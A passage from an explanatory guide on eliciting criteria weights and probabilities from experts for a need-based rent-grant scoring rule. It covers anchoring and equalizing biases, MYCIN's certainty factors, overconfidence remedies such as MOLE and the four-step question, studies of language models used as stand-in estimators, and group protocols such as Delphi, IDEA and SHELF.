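When people saw no suggestion, or saw one followed by another from the opposite end, their rent figures fell between the two extremes. The commute results were less clear. People who saw a low figure and then a high one gave a slightly lower midpoint than those who saw only low figures, and the differences across all five groups just missed statistical significance. If the group without suggestions is the fairest reference, the high figures caused most of the bias and the low ones hardly any. But nobody has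 a true value function to compare with, because people may form such preferences only while they answer.

In the usual check, the engineer asks whether two neighbouring steps on the finished curve are worth the same. This would not have caught the error, because someone whose midpoints have all moved in one direction can truthfully say yes.

These questions are also hard to answer. Sun and colleagues had to exclude 84 of the 404 people who finished the questionnaire because their midpoints were identical or outside the permitted range. An engineer sitting beside a caseworker would notice such answers at once, which is a good reason to collect weights in person rather than with an online form.

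### Weights that come out too equal

People also tend to spread weight evenly over whatever criteria they are given. According to Sun and colleagues, Jacobi and Hobbs explained this in 2007 as anchoring: people start with equal weights and adjust too little. If the caseworker starts with a third for each criterion and moves halfway to her real view, the weights become 0.474, 0.321 and 0.205, and a lost job counts for more than twice what she thinks it should.

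The same mechanism could explain the splitting effect that Fischhoff and colleagues found in fault trees. Suppose the office replaces "lost a job" with two criteria, "was dismissed" and "had hours cut", and each should get half of the original weight of 0.077. The caseworker now starts from a weight of a quarter for each criterion.

| | Her real view | Halfway from equal, three criteria | Halfway from equal, four criteria |
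|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction risk | 0.615 | 0.474 | 0.433 |
| Children | 0.308 | 0.321 | 0.279 |
| Loss of income (one criterion or two) | 0.077 | 0.205 | 0.288 |

Loss of income now carries more weight than children, although nobody decided that it should. A panel member who wanted that result could get it by proposing a more detailed list of criteria.

Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, compared five weighting methods on a transport problem with 146 students. AHP and best-worst produced less equal weights than SMART, swing and point allocation (dividing a fixed number of points among the criteria). With all five methods, weights were less equal when people used a hierarchy, weighting broad groups first and then the criteria within each group.

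Equal weights can be accurate, since some people do care equally about several criteria. The result therefore shows that the methods differ in how widely they spread the weights, but not which method best reflects people's priorities.

A hierarchy protects against splitting because caseworkers weight "loss of income" before anyone divides it. However, the grouping also changes the weights people start from. If the form groups children and loss of income under "household circumstances", someone who begins with equal shares starts with 0.5 for eviction risk and 0.25 for each of the others, instead of a third for each. The engineer can test for this effect by giving half the caseworkers one grouping and the other half a different one.

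Montibeller and von Winterfeldt advise ranking the criteria before giving any numbers, and asking people for ratios instead of letting them distribute points. They also warn that people give an indirect measure more weight than the goal it stands for. A caseworker might weight "missed payments" more heavily than the danger of eviction, even though missed payments matter only because of that danger. The remedy is to weight the danger itself and estimate separately how missed payments affect it. The rent office already does this, since Rule 2 turns missed payments into a certainty of eviction before the weight applies.

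### A weight means nothing without a range

A caseworker can give a definite answer to "How important is eviction risk compared with children?" only once she knows which differences in risk she is comparing. Liang, Brunelli and Rezaei (2022) point out that a criterion on which the alternatives hardly differ should have little influence on the choice between them, and that methods which ignore this can produce the wrong weights.

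Suppose that the office starts accepting applications only from tenants whose landlord has gone to court, and that the certainty of eviction now varies only between 0.6 and 0.8. The whole difference between the safest and the most threatened applicant is then worth 0.2 × 0.615 = 0.123, less than half of what children are worth. If the program uses the certainties as they are, the old weights remain correct. Many programs, however, stretch each criterion so that the lowest value among the applicants becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The weight of eviction risk should then fall to

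0.123 / (0.123 + 0.308 + 0.077) = 0.24

A caseworker who still thinks "eviction is what matters most" will leave its weight at 0.615, and a trivial difference in eviction risk will then count for more than the presence of a child.

The office's original score contains a milder version of this error. Rule 2 never gives a certainty above 0.8, so the weight of 5 adds at most 4 points. If the caseworkers meant a tenant who meets Rule 2 to get 5 points, compared with 3 for children, the weight should have been 5 / 0.8 = 6.25.

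Swing weighting and trade-off questions make people consider the range over which each criterion varies, which is why Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend both. SMART, AHP and best-worst, in their basic forms, let people judge importance in the abstract. An office that relied only on the Delft experiments could therefore make the mistake of choosing best-worst for its steeper weights and end up with weights that ignore the range. It can get steeper weights and still account for the range by wording every best-worst comparison as a comparison of changes: "How much more does it strengthen a claim if Rule 2 applies than if there are children in the home?"

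### Checking the weights against a choice

Since no record shows a person's true weights, the engineer can only test whether the caseworker accepts what her weights imply. The best test cases are those that two sets of weights rank differently. For example, suppose one tenant is certain to be evicted but has a job and no children, and another has children and no job but is in no danger of eviction. The caseworker's real weights rank the first tenant higher, by 0.615 to 0.385, while the weights distorted by swing rank the second higher, by 0.568 to 0.432.

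If she picks the first tenant without hesitation, the swing weights are wrong, regardless of their consistency score. If she hesitates, her view is less definite than weights with three decimals would imply. Her choice can also be biased, but she has more practice making the kind of decision the rule will make than rating importance from 10 to 100.

It also makes sense to use two methods with opposite starting points, such as SMART and swing, and to discuss the criteria whose weights differ most between them. Half the caseworkers should begin with one method and half with the other, since the first set of answers can anchor the second.

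The participants in all these experiments were students or members of the public, and the decisions had no consequences for them. This matters less for choosing a bus or a flat, because people know their own preferences best. An experienced caseworker may have firmer views about need and be less influenced by a starting value, or may only be more confident. None of the Delft experiments tested people who were setting weights for decisions about others.

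### When equal weights are good enough

An office could avoid the problem by giving every criterion the same weight. The American psychologist Robyn Dawes defended this option in 1979 in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. By "improper" he meant that the weights did not come from fitting the formula to data. The experts choose the criteria and say whether each one should raise or lower the score, and the analyst puts the criteria on a common scale and adds them up.

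In one of his examples, judges predicted the grades of graduate students from information about them. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Formulas with weights inferred from each judge's predictions averaged 0.50, because a formula applies the judge's policy consistently. Equal weights reached 0.60. Weights fitted by regression reached only 0.57 on students whose data had not been used in the fitting.

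Equal weights do well because two weighted sums of the same criteria usually rank people in much the same order. If n criteria have the same spread, every pair of them has correlation r, and the correct weights w add up to 1, the correlation between the equally weighted score and the correct one is

√[ (1 + (n − 1)r) / (n((1 − r)Σw² + r)) ]

The caseworker's weights are rather unequal, but their Σw² is 0.479, so the correlation is still high. The last column shows how many applicants would get a different decision if the office paid the half of applicants with the best scores and the scores were normally distributed.

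| Correlation between criteria | Correlation between the two scores | Different decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 10% |
| 0 | 0.83 | 19% |
| −0.3 | 0.64 | 28% |

The first row supports Dawes. When criteria tend to occur together, as signs of the same underlying problem often do, precise weights add little, and errors in them do little harm on average. Even then, one applicant in ten gets a different decision, which may be unacceptable to an office that must justify each refusal. The weights matter much more when applicants who meet one criterion are less likely to meet another, as would happen if tenants with children rarely lost their jobs.

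Weights fitted to a large and reliable set of records can also beat equal weights. In another of Dawes's examples, diagnosing psychiatric patients from a personality test, fitted weights reached a correlation of 0.46 and equal weights 0.34. His comparisons are weaker evidence about carefully elicited weights, because his judges predicted individual cases and did not give weights in answer to swing or trade-off questions.

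Equal weighting does not correct for badly chosen criteria. A useless criterion gets as much weight as a good one, and splitting one of three criteria in two raises its share of the total weight from a third to a half. Equal weights would not have fixed DUO's risk profile, because the random samples did not support including age or education as criteria.

The argument also applies only to scores that predict something. If the rent office wanted to forecast evictions, equal weights would be a sensible baseline, and elicited weights would have to predict better than equal weights on cases that weren't used to set them. But the office's score ranks applicants by need, so no outcome can show which weights are right. With equal weights, Vera and Tomas would both score 6.0, and neither would get the grant. The office would still have to defend counting children and a lost job equally.

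## Eliciting probabilities and degrees of certainty

The certainty of 0.8 in Rule 2, unlike the weights in the rent office's score, is a claim about how often tenants who miss two payments face eviction, so records could refute it. Rules need such numbers because most rules have exceptions. In the 1970s, physicians supplied rules for MYCIN, a Stanford program that diagnosed blood infections and meningitis and recommended drugs. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by the program's developers, reports that the physicians used phrases such as "suggests" or "lends credence to".

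The developers expressed these phrases as certainty factors, numbers from −1 to 1. A positive factor means the evidence raises belief in the conclusion, and a negative factor means the evidence lowers it. One rule quoted in *Details of the Consultation System* applies to rod-shaped bacteria that grow in air and are gram-negative on a standard laboratory test. It assigns a factor of 0.8 to the conclusion that they belong to the enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

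### How certainty factors combine

When two rules with positive factors x and y support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines them as

x + y(1 − x)

Two factors of 0.6 give 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84. This is reasonable if each rule contributes separate evidence. Suppose the rent office uses the formula, lowers the factor in Rule 2 to 0.6, and adds a rule with the same factor for tenants whose landlord has sent a payment reminder. If landlords' software sends a reminder automatically after the second missed payment, the reminder adds no information. The office then counts Vera's missed payments twice, which raises the certainty of her eviction from 0.6 to 0.84 and her score from 6 to 7.2, so she gets the grant.

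In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, Heckerman gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people had died after the Chernobyl disaster. The three reports should count for less if they all come from one source, but the formula for combining certainty factors treats them as separate evidence. The formula is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent, both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. To guard against double counting, the knowledge engineer can ask the expert, for any two rules with the same conclusion, whether one usually applies because the other does. If so, she should merge the rules and ask for a single number.

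She also has to explain what the number means. A certainty factor measures a change in belief, while a probability also depends on how common the conclusion is. Heckerman shows that a positive factor equals (λ − 1)/λ, where λ is how many times as common the evidence is when the conclusion is true as when it is false. In the earlier example of Bayes' theorem, λ is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the factor is 0.75. When evictions become rarer, the factor stays at 0.75, but the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.17.

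MYCIN's experts sometimes based a rule's certainty factor on value judgments as well as probability. For example, they gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics. A reader of the rule could not tell how much of the factor reflected the danger of the infection and how much reflected its probability.

### How much the exact numbers matter

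In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how sensitive MYCIN's advice was to its certainty factors. They reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every factor in the rules to a coarser scale. With four intervals, for example, the only positive values left were 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases in which the list of organisms changed | Cases in which the treatment changed |
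|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Even the crudest scale left the treatment unchanged in seven of the ten cases. MYCIN's chains of rules were short, a single rule often settled a conclusion, and one drug can work against many organisms. UT Austin's *Sensitivity Analysis*, a lecture note, adds that MYCIN cautiously treated for every organism with a certainty factor above 0.2.

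A team building a similar system need not spend long deciding whether a factor should be 0.7 or 0.8. But the test is weaker evidence about bias than about imprecision. Rounding raises some factors and lowers others, so the errors partly cancel, whereas overconfident experts may overstate all of them. If five independent rules support a conclusion and each deserves a factor of 0.2, the combined factor is 0.67. If the experts give each rule 0.3 instead, the combined factor is 0.83, so an error of 0.1 in each rule produces an error of 0.16 in the result.

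Small errors also matter near a cut-off. Many of MYCIN's factors were exactly 0.2, the lowest value that could get a conclusion past the program's threshold. If the experts had been slightly more cautious, those rules would have had no effect on their own. Similarly, rounding Vera's 0.8 to 0.75 lowers her score to 6.75, and she loses the grant. *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks* (Renooij, 2001) describes how to find such numbers by collecting rough estimates and varying them to see which ones change the results. Interviewers then question the experts more carefully about those.

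### What distorts a single expert's estimate

Even an irrelevant number in a question can act as an anchor. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) describes asking roughly 180 people on his courses for the probability that more than 8 million Muslims lived in England and Wales, and the probability that more than 2 million did. Half answered the 8 million question first, and the other half answered it second. Those who saw it first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both questions.

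An expert's own first answer can have the same effect. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (Whitehead and Curtis, 2022) describes a study in which six experts located the top of an oil or gas reservoir on a seismic image, a picture of underground layers. After receiving much more data, they changed their answers very little, and two did not change them at all.

When 412 people, from master's students to veterans, interpreted an artificial seismic image, only 21% recognised the right type of geological setting. Their answers tended to match their specialties. Whitehead and Curtis also attribute this result partly to availability. A caseworker who mostly handles court cases might overestimate how common evictions are for the same reason.

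Experts are often overconfident when they give ranges. Welsh and Begg (2018), in *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)*, report that ranges meant to contain the true value 80% of the time typically contain it less than half the time. People may keep their ranges narrow because a wide one seems uninformative. They also find it hard to distinguish between high levels of confidence. O'Hagan asked course participants how long a drive to Heathrow might take, and their first upper limit averaged about 90 minutes whether he asked for 95% confidence or near certainty. He notes that some of the measured overconfidence may be artificial, because researchers may choose test questions with surprising answers.

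A range is useful even though Rule 2 contains a single number. If the caseworker's best guess is 0.8 but she considers anything from 0.5 to 0.9 possible, the office knows that Vera's grant depends on a weak estimate and that it should look for records.

### Changing the question

Elicitation guides often advise asking for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess, so that the guess cannot anchor them, but the evidence for this order is mixed. In *Does anchoring cause overconfidence only in experts?*, Bruza, Welsh and colleagues (2011) gave 307 students questions about football and general knowledge. Students who stated a best guess first gave wider ranges than those who stated only a range. Among students who knew more about football, the average width was 7.4% of the true value with a best guess and 4.1% without. Bruza and colleagues suspect that round numbers are responsible.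 Someone who would have said "100 to 200" but has already guessed 200 may stretch the range to 300. Other studies have found the opposite effect, so the order alone is not a dependable remedy.

The four-step question adds a judgement of confidence. For Rule 2, the engineer could ask about 100 tenants who have missed two payments:

1. What is the lowest number who could plausibly face eviction?
2. What is the highest?
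3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true number lies between your lowest and highest figures?

The older three-point version sets the confidence level in advance, so the expert has to work out how wide an 80% range should be. In the four-step version, she gives a range that seems natural and then judges how confident she is in it. If she gives a low of 30, a high of 60 and a best estimate of 45, with 60% confidence, the engineer can stretch both sides by 80/60 to get an approximate 80% range of 25 to 65.

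Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested the three-point and four-step formats on health experts and ecologists in three studies with 21, 24 and 34 participants. Across the studies, 68.1% of the experts' 80% ranges contained the true value, far more than in most earlier research. Two of the studies point to an advantage for the fourth step, which reduced overconfidence in those studies by 0.61 standard deviations compared with the three-point version (confidence interval 0.04 to 1.18), so the benefit could be large or almost nothing. Still, this is among the few tests on real experts, and the extra question takes seconds. The IDEA protocol for groups also uses it.

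A quantile question fixes the probability and asks for the value, for example "What value is low enough that you see only a 10% chance of the true value being below it?" The engineer then asks for a value that the true one has only a 10% chance of exceeding. Welsh and Begg cite evidence that these two separate questions produce better ranges than one request for an 80% range, perhaps because each question takes less effort to answer.

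The expert can also divide 100% probability among intervals that cover the whole scale. Haran, Moore and Morewedge found in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010) that this worked better than asking for a 90% range, and that people considered more values when they later answered ordinary range questions. But Hu and Simmons found in *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?* (2019) that it usually made people more confident in their predictions about sports games and other people's preferences. Both results can be true, because filling in every interval draws attention to unlikely values but can also strengthen belief in the outcome the expert already favours.

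The choice of intervals also affects the answers. O'Hagan asked a small group how many medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics. The group gave "less than 60" an average probability of 7.7% when it was one category and 10.4% when he split it in two.

Asking about "100 tenants" instead of "the probability" makes the expert think about which tenants count. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that people reason naturally about frequencies, so their overconfidence should disappear if they judge how often their ranges are right. Welsh and Begg reply that people are better at judging finished ranges than at producing them, but remain overconfident. In one of their experiments, participants gave their ranges about a 75% chance of being right, but fewer than 30% of the ranges were. The participants answered in percentages rather than frequencies, so the experiment did not directly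 test Gigerenzer's idea.

### Ruling values out: the MOLE procedure

In Welsh and Begg's More-or-Less Elicitation (MOLE), the expert compares pairs of values instead of giving an estimate. A computer program starts with a very wide range, ideally set by someone other than the expert, and draws two random values from it. The expert says which is closer to the true value and how sure she is, from 50% (guessing) to 100% (certain).

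Suppose the question is how many of the 100 tenants face eviction, and the program shows 30 and 80. If the caseworker chooses 30 with certainty, the program removes everything above the midpoint, 55. Next it shows 20 and 50, and she chooses 50 with 70% confidence. The program removes nothing but records a guess of 41, which is 70% of the way from 20 to 50. After ten pairs, the values she has not ruled out form her range. Her best guess is the average of the recorded guesses, leaving out any pair with a value outside that range.

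Welsh and Begg compared MOLE with direct questions in four experiments. Every range was meant to contain the true value, and the table shows how many did.

| Task | Participants analysed | Direct questions | MOLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of circles on a screen | 31 students | Under 30% | About 85% |
| Circles again, with ten estimates per picture | 36, mostly students and graduates | 69% or 89% | 91% |
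| General knowledge | 60 students and others | 37% or 39% | 72% |
| Forecasts of prices and weather | 158 oil-industry staff | About 75% | About 93% |

In the second experiment, direct questions reached 89% when the program hid the repeated picture among others. Questioning this way took 17 minutes, compared with three for MOLE.

Much of MOLE's success comes from the width of the ranges it produces. In the first experiment, these averaged 264 circles on a starting scale of 400, while the ranges elicited directly averaged between 72 and 84. A participant who ruled out nothing would always have had a range that contained the true number. For ten of the 15 general-knowledge questions, the researchers set the starting range at zero to two or five times the true answer, which can't be done when nobody knows the answer. When they had to set a starting range for the price of silver without knowing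 the true value, they made it too narrow for some participants to reach it.

MOLE seems to protect against anchors. In *Multiple anchors and the MOLE* (Clausen and Welsh, 2018), 62 people predicted football scores after seeing an arbitrary number. The correlation between that number and their estimates was 0.27 with direct questions and 0.02 with MOLE. But MOLE's best guesses missed by 46 points on average, compared with 40 for the direct estimates. The rent office could use MOLE to learn how much a caseworker really knows, but would have little reason to prefer MOLE's best guess to her direct estimate.

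### Asking the expert to think again

It takes less effort to challenge the expert's first answer. In a hypothetical bet, the engineer asks the expert whether she would rather bet that the true number is above or below her middle estimate. If she has a preference, the estimate is in the wrong place. With a counterfactual, the engineer asks her to imagine that the true number lies outside her range and explain how that could happen. Ferretti, Guney and colleagues (2016), in *Testing best practices to reduce the overconfidence bias in multi-criteria decision analysis*, found that bets improved the middle estimate, but neither technique widened the ranges much.

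Ferretti, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt ran two further experiments with general-knowledge questions in *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision* (2023). Bets and counterfactuals again did little to widen ranges that were too narrow. Automatic stretching worked better. In this method, the analyst widens the expert's range by a fixed factor and then questions her again about the new range. If the caseworker says 40 to 60, the engineer might ask how likely the number is to be below 30 or above 70. The question leads her to consider values she would otherwise have missed.

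In Welsh and Begg's general-knowledge experiment, people who had to consider that their range might be wrong, and could then revise it, gave ranges that contained the true value 39% of the time. The figure was 37% for those who gave a range and a best guess without this step. Warnings about overconfidence and appeals to give wider ranges have also failed.

Practice with feedback shows experts their errors more concretely than a warning does. The engineer might ask a caseworker for 80% ranges on 20 facts from the office's records, such as how many of last year's applicants had children. If nine ranges contain the answer instead of the expected 16, she can see how much wider to make them. Renooij writes that feedback on true frequencies helps experts adjust, and recommends practising on questions from the same field, but warns that seeing many mistakes can discourage them. The engineer can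 later use the same test to weight each expert's estimates.

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues point out in *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) that a realistic test is expensive because it needs many highly qualified people to perform long, unfamiliar tasks.

### Language models as stand-in experts

A language model can answer hundreds of numerical questions in the time a caseworker needs for one interview. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, tested eleven models on 400 questions about personality traits, health and jobs. The researchers calculated the answers from survey and other data, so the models could not repeat published figures. The typical error was 16% to 24% of the true value for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and about 90% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

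All the models were severely overconfident. Their 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with rough-estimation questions, where 99% ranges contained the answer 65% of the time.

The models also underestimated how common health conditions and habits are. On questions from an American health survey, their median answer was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. Hobor and colleagues call this anchoring, but the prompts contained no starting value, so it seems to be a tendency to treat things as rare. A model with the same tendency could understate how often tenants are evicted.

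More reasoning time did not consistently improve the answers. In a small additional test, web search made them worse overall and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error by 140%. Asking a model for several estimates does not reliably remove its biases either, according to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026).

A statistical correction called conformal prediction did work. The analyst tests the model on questions with known answers, divides the error in each estimate by the width of its range, and finds the value that 95% of these ratios do not exceed. If that value is 2.5, an estimate of 35 with a range of 30 to 40 becomes 35 ± 25, or 10 to 60. After this correction, most of the ranges contained the true value about 95% of the time.

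The correction leaves the best guess unchanged, and it works only if the questions with known answers resemble the new ones. An office with enough eviction records to correct a model could often estimate the certainty in Rule 2 directly from those records. Larger models were more accurate in these tests, so newer ones may give more accurate best guesses, but their guesses about one city's landlords will still be poorly informed unless someone supplies the facts. If the office wants a model's figure as a second opinion, the engineer should show it to the caseworkers only after they have written down their own figures, so that it doesn't anchor them.

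## Running the group so that no member dominates

Once several experts have each given a figure for Rule 2, the office has to combine those figures into one. An analyst can do this with a formula (mathematical aggregation), or the experts can talk until they settle on a figure (behavioural aggregation). Talking lets the experts learn from each other, but one member or faction can dominate the panel.

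Suppose five panel members estimate how many of 100 tenants who have missed two payments will face eviction, and their answers are 20, 25, 30, 35 and 90. The median is 30. The head of the unit, who said 90, then argues very confidently for her figure, and the other four move halfway towards it. The answers are now 55, 57.5, 60, 62.5 and 90, and the median is 60. This doubles the certainty in Rule 2 from 0.3 to 0.6. A tenant who has missed two payments, has a child and has lost a job would score 8 instead of 6.5 and get the grant.

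Using the median, as the RAND/UCLA method does, protects a panel's result from one extreme answer, but only if the other members keep their own answers.

### How dominance works

A member who doesn't outrank the others can still dominate by speaking first. Suppose all five members are equals, and each gives a figure halfway between their private estimate and the average of the figures they have heard so far.

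| Who speaks first | Private estimates in speaking order | Figures spoken aloud | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member with the highest estimate | 90, 20, 25, 30, 35 | 90, 55, 49, 47, 48 | 49 |
| The member with the lowest estimate | 20, 25, 30, 35, 90 | 20, 23, 26, 29, 57 | 26 |

The private views are the same in both rows, but the median is almost twice as high in the first. Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues call this kind of chain an informational cascade in a chapter of Sutherland's *Transforming Conservation* (2022). People begin to doubt their own view when earlier speakers disagree with it, and may keep contrary evidence to themselves. In a reputational cascade, people keep their view but hide it to protect their standing or avoid hostility. Anonymity helps against reputational cascades but does little against informational ones, because someone who has started to doubt a figure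 will doubt it on a secret ballot too. Experts can guard against informational cascades by writing down their own figures before hearing anyone else's.

Rank adds to the effect of speaking order. Junior members often hesitate to contradict senior ones, although status is a poor guide to accuracy, as was seen in the Australian workshops. The chapter in Sutherland's book cites a study of 211 teams and 969 face-to-face discussions in which talking improved accuracy only if the more accurate members were already the more confident ones. Following the confident member is sensible in such a team, but a panel rarely knows whether its more confident members are also the more accurate ones.

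Pressure to agree can come from the tasks a group is given. In an experiment described in the same chapter, some groups first practised agreeing by designing a poster together, while others practised disagreeing by debating their differences over a new tax law. All the groups then had to choose the best candidate for a job from information scattered among their members. Before the discussion, 11% of members in both kinds of group favoured the right candidate. Afterwards, 67% of those who had practised disagreeing did, compared with 22% of those who had practised agreeing. A facilitator who opens with "we need to reach a common position by four o'clock" may therefore harm the group's judgement before it starts discussing evictions.

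### Talk about what everyone already knows

Even a polite group of equals can go wrong if its members spend their time discussing what they all already know. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) explains the problem with seven arguments for option A and four for option B. Suppose option A is adding serious illness to the rent office's criteria, and option B is leaving it out. Each of three panel members knows all four arguments against adding illness, one argument for it that the others also know, and two more that no other member knows. Every member therefore sees three arguments for and four against, and prefers to leave illness out, although the panel as a whole holds seven for and four against.

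A full exchange would correct the mistake, but the arithmetic works against it. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any argument they know, an argument known to all three comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66, and one known to a single member with probability 0.3. The panel can then expect to hear

4 × 0.66 = 2.6 arguments against, and 0.66 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.5 in favour.

Stasser and Titus add a second bias, which makes matters worse: people tend to recall and offer arguments for the option they already prefer.

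In one experiment, students met in groups of four to choose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. When every member had read the full profiles, 83% of the groups chose A. In other groups, each member had read only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones. The members of each group still had the complete profiles between them, but these groups tended to choose whichever candidate had the most support at the start. Tests of what members remembered suggested that discussion had reinforced their distorted impressions of the candidates.

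In a later experiment, reported in *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had three-person groups work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Members talked more about what they all knew, but the quality of the decision depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. So a facilitator should begin with the reasons that only one member has written down. In the rent office, the group would then discuss the hospital social worker's knowledge of illness first instead of in the last ten minutes.

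### Delphi: anonymous rounds

In the Delphi method, the experts never meet. Each answers the questions alone and gives reasons. A facilitator then sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names, and the experts revise their answers if they wish. After two or three rounds, the facilitator takes the mean or median of the final answers.

Delphi limits the effect of speaking order by having everyone answer the first round before seeing other people's answers, and it limits the effect of rank by keeping the feedback anonymous. The feedback can still draw people towards the majority, especially when the organisers continue until the group agrees. Users of the method have set the threshold for agreement anywhere from 51% to 80% of respondents (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024, *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*). A version from the European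 Food Safety Authority avoids the need for agreement by fixing the number of rounds and averaging the final answers.

The drawback of keeping experts apart is that nobody notices when they are confused. O'Hagan recounts in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that in the authority's first attempt at this version, the experts received detailed instructions by email, and their answers showed that they had either not read or not understood them.

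### IDEA: private, then open, then private again

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes how to run it. After an introductory meeting, the experts investigate the questions and send in private estimates, usually in answer to the four-step question. They may consult anyone except each other. The analyst plots all the estimates on one graph, labelled with codenames.

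The experts then talk in person, by telephone or by email to clarify what the questions mean and compare evidence. The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks, for example, what could make the true figure very high. The experts don't have to agree, and afterwards each makes a second private estimate. The analyst averages these second estimates.

The first private estimate guards against the influence of speaking order. The second guards against pressure to agree, because a member can agree in the meeting and still write down a different number. The discussion between the two estimates is the weak point, because members can usually recognise each other's voices and job titles despite the codenames.

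In the guide's example, a group estimated the density of starfish on a reef. Everyone but one expert said 0.50 starfish per survey tow or less, but that expert's estimate was so high that it pulled the group's average to 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their figures and the average fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. Discussion brought the average much closer to the true value, but taking the median of the original estimates would have removed most of the error without any discussion.

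### SHELF: agreeing on behalf of an impartial observer

SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, relies most on discussion and therefore on the facilitator. O'Hagan, one of its developers, describes these steps:

1. The organisers choose four to eight experts. They avoid inviting anyone who would naturally defer to another member. A very senior expert with fixed opinions can send in a written statement instead of attending.
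2. They compile a dossier of the evidence, and every expert can add to it.
3. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, and then the values that divide this range into equally likely parts.
4. The facilitator reveals these judgements and asks for the reasons behind them, drawing out quiet members and restraining talkative ones. An argument does not count twice because two people make it.
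5. The group agrees on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after seeing the private judgements and hearing the discussion.

Each of these steps makes it harder for one member to dominate. Of everything in the three protocols, the dossier best addresses the problem Stasser and Titus found, because it shares one member's private evidence with the whole group before the meeting. The last step lets the caseworkers ask how much weight an outside observer would give the argument made by the head of the unit, so they no longer have to give in to her or defeat her. The facilitator might ask how likely the observer would think it is that more than 40 tenants face eviction, but avoids asking for the observer's median because the members would then bargain over their own medians.

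The last step is also where SHELF is most vulnerable to group pressure, because the members complete it aloud in front of each other. O'Hagan reports that, in his experience, experts have never failed to agree on the observer's view. This may be because the device works very well, but it could also be because members find it uncomfortable to hold out against colleagues.

He has a good argument against using a formula instead. A decision-maker wants to know what it is reasonable to believe, and an average of five people's probabilities may be a figure that none of them, and no sensible outsider, believes. The final figure in his method at least represents what the imaginary observer would believe.

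### Convergence and accuracy

Experts' answers usually move closer together after a discussion, and organisers tend to report this as a success. The next table shows two discussions that both end in closer agreement. In the first, the other members give way to the head of the unit. In the second, the head realises that she misread the question and counted every tenant who gets a warning letter, so she changes her answer to 30.

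| | Before | Four members give way | One member corrects a misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 20, 25, 30, 35, 90 | 55, 57.5, 60, 62.5, 90 | 20, 25, 30, 35, 30 |
| Gap between lowest and highest | 70 | 35 | 15 |
| Mean | 40 | 65 | 28 |
| Error of the mean if the truth is 30 | 10 | 35 | 2 |

Only someone who knows the true figure can tell which kind of convergence has taken place.

The New Zealand study has this limitation. In *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, Singh, Sinner and colleagues (2017) asked people with long experience of two coastal bays to score threats to fisheries, shellfish farming, recreation and biodiversity, from 0 (no harm) to 1 (people could no longer enjoy the benefit at all). The experts gave a best estimate and a range in an interview, attended a workshop, and then scored the threats again in private. Fourteen people completed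 both rounds of scoring.

The best estimates moved closer together for all four subjects, with the average distance from the group's mean falling by 0.044 to 0.076. The ranges widened by 0.091 to 0.159. All these changes were statistically significant, though the one for fisheries estimates rests on five comparisons from two people.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the workshop reduced overconfidence and find no evidence of groupthink, the tendency of a group to settle on an agreeable view and become too sure of it. Groupthink should make ranges narrower, and these became wider. But nobody knows the true scores, so the wider ranges may not be better. Deference could also widen a range. A junior member who had said "20 to 40" and then heard a respected colleague say 90 might change the range to "20 to 90" to be safe.

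Some of the convergence clearly came from agreeing on terms. Before the workshop, experts had named farming, forestry and land clearing as threats, often because all three wash soil into the sea. Afterwards they named the sediment itself. The recreation experts ranked sediment among their main concerns only after hearing the fisheries and biodiversity experts. They may have learned something from those experts, or deferred to them because they seemed to know more.

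### What the trials with known answers found

The reef study is more informative because its organisers later learned most of the answers. Of the 58 people who completed both rounds, 44 changed at least one best estimate. Hemming and colleagues found that 36 of these 44 became more accurate overall and eight became less accurate. The typical group's 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% afterwards. Six of the eight groups became more accurate, and two became less accurate.

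The gains were small and uneven. When individuals changed a best estimate, they typically improved it in two cases out of three, but when a group's average changed, it improved only 52% of the time. The groups still gained a little overall because their improvements were larger than their losses. Some individual gains were enormous because participants corrected answers to questions they had misread. One participant had written 60 for the number of starfish and changed it to 0.6 after checking the data.

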